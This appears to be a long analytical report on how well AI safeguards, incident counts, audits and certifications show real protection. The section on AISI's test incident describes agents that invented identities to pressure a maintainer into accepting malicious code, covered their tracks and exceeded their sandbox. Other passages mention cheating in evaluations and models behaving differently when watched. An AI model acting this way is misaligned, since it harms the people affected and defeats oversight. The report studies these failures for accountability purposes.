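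METR independently reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from AI automating research was very low, and found serious gaps. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The review did not cover safeguards against misuse, but it shows why a structured argument needs a reader who did not help to write it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

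Mowshowitz objects to how Anthropic breaks down the risk of misalignment in its August report. The company multiplies the probability of a problem by the expected harm and by the share of that harm that its mitigations fail to prevent. He argues that this formula is true by definition but helps only if someone can measure its parts. He also points out that Anthropic has no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" risk, and that ruling out a list of known dangers gives little assurance about dangers not on the list.

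Clymer and colleagues concede much of this about their own work. They call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. Using pessimistic inputs throughout would not solve the problem, because the developer would then "cry wolf" and bear needless costs. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a verbal rating does not.

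This defence is persuasive as long as the developer publishes the inputs to its estimate and shows how the result changes when they change. In the invented example, a board with a threshold of 0.3 added successes a year would approve the assistant if it assumed ten attempts a year and reject it if it assumed fifteen. The directors should know before they vote that their decision depends on a guess about how many people want to commit mass murder.

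The method is much more reliable for common harms, because the company can measure the inputs and check the result. Suppose the bank's agent receives 500 fraudulent refund requests a month, averaging $900 each, and its controls miss 10% of them. The expected loss is $45,000 a month. If the bank's accounts show that it lost $90,000, at least one of the inputs is wrong, and the bank can find out which.

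## What do incidents and real-world misuse show about safeguards?

Safeguards exist to prevent harm, so records of actual harm are the most direct evidence of whether they work, but also the hardest to interpret. Serious incidents are rare, victims and companies do not report all of them, and a company often learns of misuse from the same monitors it is trying to evaluate.

The number on record is roughly

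recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share reported.

Suppose fraudsters trick the bank's refund agent 100 times in one quarter, and the bank detects and records 30 of the cases. It then installs a better monitor, which detects 60% of frauds instead of 30%. The next quarter, fraud falls by 30% to 70 cases, but the bank records 42, which is 40% more than before.

The bank can estimate how much fraud it is missing if it has a second way of finding it. Suppose the monitor finds 60 frauds, a separate review of payment records finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. The review caught 24 of the monitor's 60, or 40%. If the two methods are independent, the review also caught about 40% of all frauds, so there were about 100. The two lists together contain 76, so both methods missed about 24. The number missed is higher if both methods tend to find the same obvious cases.

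*AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, warns that AI's help often leaves no trace in the technical records of a cyberattack. AI-assisted attacks are therefore probably more common, and possibly much more common, than any security company can prove.

### Millions of banned accounts

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. The counts below start with the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans.

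| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Misuse may have grown, Anthropic may have gained users or become better at catching offenders, or a few spammers may have opened thousands of accounts. Readers can't tell which, because Anthropic publishes these counts without the total number of accounts, the reasons for the bans, or an estimate of how many people were behind the banned accounts.

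The stated grounds for a ban also changed. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) also listed violations of its commercial terms and of its policy on which countries it serves. Banning someone who wrote harmless code from an unsupported country would add to the total without preventing the kind of misuse a board worries about.

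The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled, which suggests that bans may have become less accurate, although Anthropic may instead have become more lenient. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the total, but the share that were mistakes may be higher. There was only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and some people who were wrongly banned probably left without appealing.

Anthropic's child-safety figures show how an extra detector can raise the number of reports. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Most came from comparing files with a list of known images, but 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not on the list. Without that classifier, Anthropic would have sent about 13% fewer reports, even with the same users. The figure for the previous half-year,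 5,005, counts pieces of content instead of reports, so comparing the two doesn't show a trend.

### What "disrupted" means

Developers also publish case studies of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. They help readers learn how attackers work, but readers can't calculate a rate from them.

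Anthropic stopped two of the operations in the report only after they had done serious damage. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude to build hacking tools and rebuild them whenever security software detected them. It targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. In the other case, a criminal used a victim's stolen access key to Claude for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A board would learn more from the time between first misuse and ban, and from the damage done in that time, than from the number of operations disrupted.

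Anthropic reports that only one of the misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that case was illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. The cyber safeguards on these models may well explain why there were so few cases, but the comparison does not account for other explanations. Fable 5 was unavailable for part of the period, attackers could choose Anthropic's less guarded models, and the reported cases exclude any misuse of Fable that Anthropic did not detect.

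Selection affects larger collections too. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found 482 attack techniques. It chose these accounts because it knew enough about what their users had done, so careful attackers who revealed little are likely to be under-represented.

OpenAI's counts have similar gaps. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. This running total can only rise, and the share of active networks disrupted can't be calculated because nobody knows how many were active.

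OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI rated their impact in the lowest category of a scale for influence operations, because most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. This rating measures outcomes, but it is little evidence that banning the accounts worked, since the campaigns seem to have failed because few people paid attention to them.

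### Public registers and reports required by law

Public incident databases draw on news coverage. The OECD entry *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), for example, has an AI-generated summary and an explanation of whether the event counts as an incident or only a hazard. The number of entries depends on what journalists find out and consider worth reporting. A year with few entries could mean that less went wrong or that companies kept more incidents private.

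Reports required by law could be more complete, but not all of them cover incidents. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), required by a European law on online platforms, covers content moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai, so most of its figures measure activity rather than incidents. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is closer to what a regulator needs, but a company can report only the incidents it notices. A regulator would also need to know how much people used each system before comparing two companies' totals.

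One investigation in 2026 did report how many transcripts were reviewed. Anthropic knew of four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests because of a misconfiguration, after testers had told it that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then searched past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

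This is much better evidence than four incidents with no description of how thorough the search was. Finding all four known cases also gives a rough check on the search's recall, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The investigators also already knew about these four, so they may have designed a search that was especially good at finding them.

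### Designs that could show cause

Even a complete count of incidents would not show why they rose or fell, so a company also needs a baseline for how many would have happened without the control.

The simplest design compares harm before and after a change. Suppose the bank's monthly fraud losses fall from $90,000 to $60,000 among customers under a new control, while losses among similar customers still under the old rules fall from $90,000 to $75,000. The control then accounts for about $15,000 of the $30,000 fall. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The bank can check whether they did so in earlier months.

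A staged rollout introduces the control to one group at a time, ideally in random order, and compares each group with the groups that don't have it yet. Companies often release software gradually anyway, so this adds little work. The strongest design assigns the control at random. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval, described earlier, would have been far more convincing if the company had randomly assigned users to the two modes instead of letting them choose.

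Randomisation can still mislead if blocked attackers move to the unprotected group. Suppose each half of the bank's customer accounts would normally have 50 frauds. The control stops 30 in the protected half, but the fraudsters switch to accounts in the other half, which then has 80. Comparing 20 frauds with 80 suggests a 75% reduction, although the total is still 100. The bank could avoid this by switching the control on for every account in randomly chosen weeks, provided fraudsters can't wait for the weeks when it is off. It should also count frauds from its payment records, not the control's own logs.

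Random assignment works poorly for rare harms. If a serious incident occurs once in a million sessions, a company would need roughly 45 million sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a control had halved the rate. For the worst harms, removing a filter from half the users would also be indefensible. A company could instead test an extra safeguard on top of the existing ones and measure a more common outcome, such as harmful answers that reach users.

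None of the ban counts or case studies described above uses a design like these. They show that developers find and stop some misuse, but not how much misuse the safeguards prevented.

### Where blocked attackers go

An attacker banned by one AI company can move to a competitor or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Criminologists call this displacement. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), underground markets also sell jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services.

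How much displacement matters depends on how many attackers move and how well they do afterwards. If a share *d* of blocked attackers switch to another model, and they then cause a share *s* of the harm they would have caused before, the safeguard's net effect on those attackers' harm is a reduction of

1 − *d* × *s*.

If 80% of users switch to another model and do 70% as much harm with it, the net reduction in harm is 44%, although the company's own records would show a reduction of 100%.

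Nobody knows the real values, but open-weight alternatives are getting better. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that there is little point in arguing over who may use Anthropic's Mythos. That goes too far if the gap is still several months, because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws with the stronger model. Even so, a safeguard on one company's model would then mostly delay misuse.

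On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using software built for testing defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models, so when a developer bans one of their accounts, the customers may just move to another.

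The NCSC's account is consistent with displacement but doesn't establish it. Martin's report of it contains no counts and no evidence that the attackers had first tried a guarded model and failed. The agency also said that these tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so they may make up a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks. Ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, so a company worried about being hacked depends more on its own defences than on the safeguards on any particular model.

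Security firms' caseloads are another imperfect measure, because a firm that is already full will record no more cases even if attacks increase. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some firms blame AI for a rise in attacks that they can't keep up with, though others in the industry disagree.

Some attackers don't switch to other models even when they could. OpenAI had reported that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasised locally run open-weight models, yet the two groups it banned in 2026 used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not say why. Other attackers use several models at once, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so a ban removes only one of their tools. To measure displacement to other models, investigators would have to record which models attackers used in each incident,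 and Sophos found that hard to establish.

### Agents that attacked real people during a test

In August 2026 AISI disclosed an incident in its own laboratory. It had been testing seven models as agents on hacking challenges in simulated computer networks. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

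In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

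AISI counted 19 such actions across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions were not independent, since most belonged to one sustained effort, and one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Neither the number of actions nor the number of runs is a sound basis for estimating how often this would happen elsewhere.

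The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see what the models could do, so the incident can't show whether those classifiers would have stopped the agents. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear solvable only by going beyond the intended limits, though agents misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

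Still, the incident revealed things that earlier tests had not. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, AISI had reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, but it had not seen agents try to manipulate real people. It had also assumed that models with alignment training did not need explicit instructions to avoid such behaviour. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

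The incident also exposed a weakness in monitoring. The agents' actions began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of that alert, which general security monitoring raised after detecting traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. No system was monitoring the agents' behaviour as they worked. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

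In response, AISI began building detailed limits on what its simulated networks can reach on the internet. Its other evaluations already had such limits. It also began introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. It is redesigning its tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

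These controls are sensible, but the announcement shows only that they exist or soon will. AISI could test them by replaying the 19 recorded actions and counting how many the new limits and monitoring stop. It has already built simulations that test whether models carry out unsanctioned attacks of this kind, and in September it found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI therefore can't count on newer models to behave better and has to rely on the limits and monitoring.

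## What does an audit opinion or certificate vouch for?

An auditor who gives a clean opinion vouches for a specific claim, measured against specific criteria, on one date or over a period. The opinion can be good evidence that a runtime control existed and operated. For AI systems, the claim and criteria usually don't cover whether the control catches what it should, and when they don't, the opinion is not evidence that it does.

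### How an assurance engagement works

Auditors who check claims outside financial accounts often follow *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*, issued by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards. An engagement under ISAE 3000 involves a practitioner who examines a matter, the organisation responsible for that matter, and the people who will rely on the practitioner's conclusion.

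Suppose the managers of the bank with the refund agent claim that the agent's controls operated as described from January to December. The auditor judges that claim against a set of rules, called criteria. These could be the bank's own policy, under which the gateway refuses every refund of $1,000 or more and a person reviews every refund the fraud detector flags. The auditor collects evidence using the kinds of test described earlier, such as inspecting records and re-performing controls, and may also ask outsiders for confirmation. The auditor then gives the directors and the regulator a conclusion with one of two levels of assurance.

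| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the conclusion is wrong | Acceptable, but higher | Low, though never zero |
| Typical work | Mainly questions and analysis of figures | Also detailed testing of controls and records |
| Typical wording | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the claim is wrong | "In our opinion", the claim is right "in all material respects" |

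According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), levels of assurance differ mainly in how much they increase users' confidence. In a limited assurance conclusion, the auditor states that nothing came to their attention, but an auditor who looked at very little could state the same. A director should therefore read the auditor's description of the work as well as the conclusion. That description can also be uninformative. When the IAASB's staff drafted *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), they worried that model wording would encourage boilerplate.

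Reasonable assurance also leaves room for error. Suppose the auditor picks 25 of the year's flagged refunds at random and finds a reviewer's name on every one. At 95% confidence, up to about 11% of all the flagged refunds could still lack a reviewer. A sample of 60 with the same result would lower that bound to about 5%. Neither sample tests whether the reviewers recognise fraud, only whether somebody signed.

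An auditor who can't give a clean conclusion has three alternatives. A qualified conclusion means the claim is right except in some respect, and an adverse one means it is wrong. A disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to conclude anything.

### A true opinion that says little

Suppose the bank chooses an easier criterion, that the fraud detector must scan every refund request. The auditor compares the detector's logs with the payment ledger, finds a scan for each refund and gives a clean opinion with reasonable assurance. That opinion would still be correct if the detector caught only 5% of frauds. More thorough auditing would only make the directors more certain that the scans took place.

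ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the auditor must consider whether they are suitable before accepting the work. But relevance depends on the claim. A criterion about scanning is relevant to a claim about scanning, so a company that makes a narrow claim can use a weak criterion and still meet the requirement.

A better claim would be that the bank's detector stops at least 90% of planted frauds and wrongly blocks no more than 1% of honest requests in monthly tests. An auditor could check this by re-running a test with fresh cases, and the opinion would then be about recall, the share of frauds the detector stops.

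### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report is an assurance report on a company that provides services to others, such as a cloud supplier. Auditors prepare it under the standards of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. They assess the company's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which always cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

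In a type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, often six to twelve months, and lists each test and any exceptions the auditor found. This list is often more useful to a board than the opinion, since an auditor can give a clean opinion despite some exceptions.

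The criteria are general, and each company chooses its own controls to meet them. A company that supplies a fraud detector could get a clean type 2 report by showing that only authorised engineers changed the detector's threshold and that someone approved each change. These controls make an unnoticed weakening of the detector less likely, but the auditor doesn't have to measure the detector's recall. The supplier may also leave its own suppliers out of the report, so a report on the firm that sells an agent may not cover the firm that runs the model.

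Auditors' usual approach to automated controls is also a problem for classifiers. The PCAOB's standard for financial controls lets auditors rely partly on earlier tests of a fully automated control, on the grounds that human failure doesn't generally cause such controls to break down. This makes sense for the $1,000 refund limit, which applies the same rule to every request, but not for a classifier, which can stop one fraudulent request and allow another that differs by a few words.

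The AICPA is revising the criteria. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures companies use to manage their AI. A certifier checks, among other things, that the company assesses the risks and effects of its AI, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Certification is fairly new. According to Sensiba, an audit firm, the American accreditation body ANAB first accredited a certifier for the standard in September 2024.

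The standard lists 38 controls in an annex, and a company may leave some out if it can justify doing so. The company also decides what to monitor and measure. Two banks could therefore hold the same certificate even if one bank's fraud detector caught 90% of frauds and the other's caught 30%, provided both followed a sound process for managing the risk. Over several years, the second bank's process should lead it to notice and fix the problem. The certificate is evidence that such a process exists, but not of what the process has achieved so far.

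### AIUC-1 and testing the agent itself

AIUC-1 is a newer certification for individual AI agents. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies, audits and insures agents. Certification combines an audit of the applicant's controls with technical tests of the agent. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI products had gained the certificate after more than 900 tests on subjects including hallucinations, content safety and prompt injection.

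This comes closer to measuring whether safeguards work than a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. But the number of tests measures only how much testing was done. Even if 100 of them were prompt injections and none worked, the success rate of similar attacks could still be 3%, by the rule of three.

AIUC updates the AIUC-1 standard and retests agents every quarter. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers need to ask for the quarterly results. He also advises checking for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, because AIUC-1 covers the agent but not the management around it. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance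 Certification*).

The independence of an AIUC-1 certificate depends partly on AIUC's several roles. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, describes a process of about four to eight weeks in which AIUC's team finds gaps in the client's controls, helps the client fix them and then runs the technical tests. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the same firm helped design the controls under review. Desai also welcomes the joint offering, and Schellman, the firm she runs, sells AIUC-1 audits.

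Two features reduce the conflict. Separate firms can audit the operational controls, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI, the British standards body, doing this. AIUC also sells insurance, and an insurer that certifies unsafe agents may have to pay for the damage they cause. That gives it an incentive to test properly, but the incentive is weaker for catastrophes because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit.

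### Internal audit and outside evaluation

Internal auditors can examine a control all year and plant test cases without warning, which few outsiders can do, so they are well placed to measure whether reviewers notice fraudulent refunds. But they work for the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the developers of the most advanced AI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance by itself.

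Outside technical evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, test a model or its safeguards directly. They can report an attack success rate or the hours needed to find a jailbreak, which SOC 2 auditors and ISO certifiers don't normally measure. But Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside work measures what a system does instead of verifying what the company says about it, partly because companies' claims about their safeguards are too vague to verify.

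### The audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced the fullest record so far of independent audits of complex algorithms. Since 2024, the largest online platforms and search engines have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. For each one that applies, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must recommend improvements for either of the last two.

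*From regulation to reality*, an article in the trade magazine Compact, reports that 18 of 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion from auditors in the first round. The exception was Wikipedia. In the second round, late in 2025, Compact counted 19 negative opinions among the 21 platforms that had published. The pornography site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments.

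The conclusions on individual obligations look much better. KPMG (2026), itself a DSA auditor, calculated that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. Both sets of figures can be right because a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. A negative overall opinion therefore doesn't show whether a platform failed one obligation or thirty.

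The fall in negative conclusions is weak evidence that platforms became safer. They may have fixed the problems their auditors found, but the second round also included four new platforms, and some auditors changed. The most negative conclusions in the second round concerned content moderation, according to KPMG. This area is the most similar to the filters on an AI system. The civil-liberties group Liberties compared the platforms' own risk reports from both rounds and found no meaningful change in how the platforms described and addressed threats to elections and civic debate.

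### How deeply did the auditors test?

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) uses the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to compare how the auditors, EY and KPMG, tested three rules about algorithms.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes during the period |
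| No profiling-based adverts to users who are minors with "reasonable certainty" | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figure | Treated the age that users had stated as reasonable certainty | Declined to conclude on a related duty to protect minors, because the European Commission was investigating it |
| No adverts targeted with sensitive personal data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts made the advertiser responsible for the data | Checked that the system blocked adverts with forbidden keywords |

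The audit of Meta's two platforms shows the effect of a weak criterion. If "reasonable certainty" means the age a user typed in, Meta complies by showing no personalised adverts to people who say they are under 18, even if it shows them to a 13-year-old who claims to be 25. The auditor's positive conclusion can be correct under that definition without establishing how many children see the adverts. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also highlights compliance benchmarks that the platforms defined themselves.

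The checks on sensitive data have a similar gap. An advertiser who can't select a religion or an illness might reach much the same people through permitted categories, and a test of the menu or a list of keywords wouldn't reveal this.

Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted that they could not test something, while the other platforms received positive conclusions despite comparable difficulties. The auditors' candour seems to have counted against TikTok. A regulator who ranked platforms by their audit opinions could therefore penalise the platform with the most careful auditor.

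The study covers four reports and three rules. The researchers read only the public versions, so some of the missing methods and figures may be in confidential annexes. They were also arguing for their own method, in which auditors create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them. For example, an auditor could set up accounts that state an adult age but behave like teenagers, and count the personalised adverts they receive. This is like planting known frauds in a bank's refund queue. It would measure how well the rule protects children, whatever definition the platform had chosen.

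### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's bias audits of hiring tools measure outcomes but have no pass mark. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The employer must publish the ratio but may keep using the tool, although a ratio that low could help an applicant sue under other laws.

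In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that largely replace human judgement and leaves each employer to decide whether its own tool qualifies. An employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to decide that its tool doesn't qualify. The published ratios may therefore come from the fairer tools, and averaging them would not show how biased hiring tools are in general.

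The city's enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor who tested Anthropic's public products in 2025 could have found the biology classifiers working there, even though they were switched off for the company's contractors.

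The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Confidence in the conclusion | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | No glaring problems in one system; the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust | Already |
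| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view of the model's workings, samples of logs, full safety cases, interviews with staff | Practice matches policy in the areas examined, assuming the company isn't deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including the model's weights and internal messages about safety | Very likely correct, unless the company is engaged in sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
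| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Holds even if a well-resourced company is trying hard to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

The levels measure how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest level, AAL-1, would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. But they recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which could all gain work if companies followed this advice.

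In January 2026 the best existing work was at AAL-1, and most outside evaluations published since then still fit that level. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, while AAL-2 requires months. METR's critical review of Anthropic's case on automated research came closer to AAL-2, but it covered only one section of one report. No developer appears to have published an audit that fully meets AAL-2, which also requires interviews across the company and a check that the tested model is the one customers use.

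On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Later that month, developers and the White House announced an accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether safeguards work. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do this or what counts as independent. One developer could therefore meet the commitment with an AAL-2 audit and another with a week of light testing.

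### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may hesitate to criticise a client they hope to keep. A possible example is the DSA audit of the social network X. The auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, including on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) recounts that X then hired a different firm, BDO. Companies change auditors for many reasons, so the switch does not prove that BDO was more lenient, but other firms that audit platforms will have noticed that X replaced a critical auditor.

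Common safeguards include fees that don't depend on the result, limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, and a waiting period before people move between auditor and client. Brundage and colleagues think these are insufficient if the audited company can still choose another auditor next year. They suggest considering payment by insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy, but don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work.

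The best evidence comes from pollution control. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than conventionally hired ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the source of payment. Factory emissions are also far easier to measure than AI jailbreaks. Still, the experiment is rare evidence that better auditing reduced harm as well as making reports more accurate.

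### What auditors are allowed to see

Companies have good reasons to restrict access, since a leak of a model's weights or a working jailbreak could cause the harm the audit is meant to prevent. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from published findings, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and regards any right to remove material as a fatal concession. A reasonable compromise is to let an outsider read the full version and state publicly whether the removals were justified, as METR has done for one of Anthropic's documents. If the company refuses access without good reason, the auditor can qualify the conclusion or decline to give one.

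Chiodo thinks that auditors mainly need access to people and that documents alone are not enough. Embedding evaluators in the company would give them that access. But evaluators who work and socialise with the staff may find it harder to criticise them, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would help, but it would replace people just as they come to understand the company.

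Auditing an AI model also differs from auditing a financial ledger because the model may behave differently when an auditor is using it. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that AI models' behavior varied with who they were told the user was. They tended to answer more cautiously when told the user worked for an AI company. The effects were small on average. To avoid them, auditors could sample a model's ordinary conversations with customers, but Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt objects that such samples don't reveal new problems before they occur. Auditors probably need both samples and staged tests.

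### Too few experts, and reports that age

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at the start of 2026. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Accounting firms have many more staff, but the DSA audits suggest that skill in checking procedures doesn't automatically extend to testing algorithms. To fill such gaps, a lead auditor usually hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole conclusion. This works only if the lead auditor understands enough to notice when a specialist has tested the wrong thing.

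Even an excellent audit may soon be out of date. A certificate issued for GPT-5.5 in May 2026 could have been wrong by July, given the drop in refusals that Marshall and colleagues measured. TikTok's auditors similarly could not establish what every change to the recommendation system had done during the year.

More frequent audits would help, but nobody can repeat a full audit after every update. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the schedule to how fast each part changes: a yearly review of governance, an extra review after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of the live system's behaviour. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changed. Auditors and companies would still have to agree on which changes are large enough to matter. Certificates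 would hardly ever be valid if every small update counted, but a company that made this decision itself could keep its certificate for a system the auditor had never tested.

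## What has happened when authorities challenged claims about safeguards?

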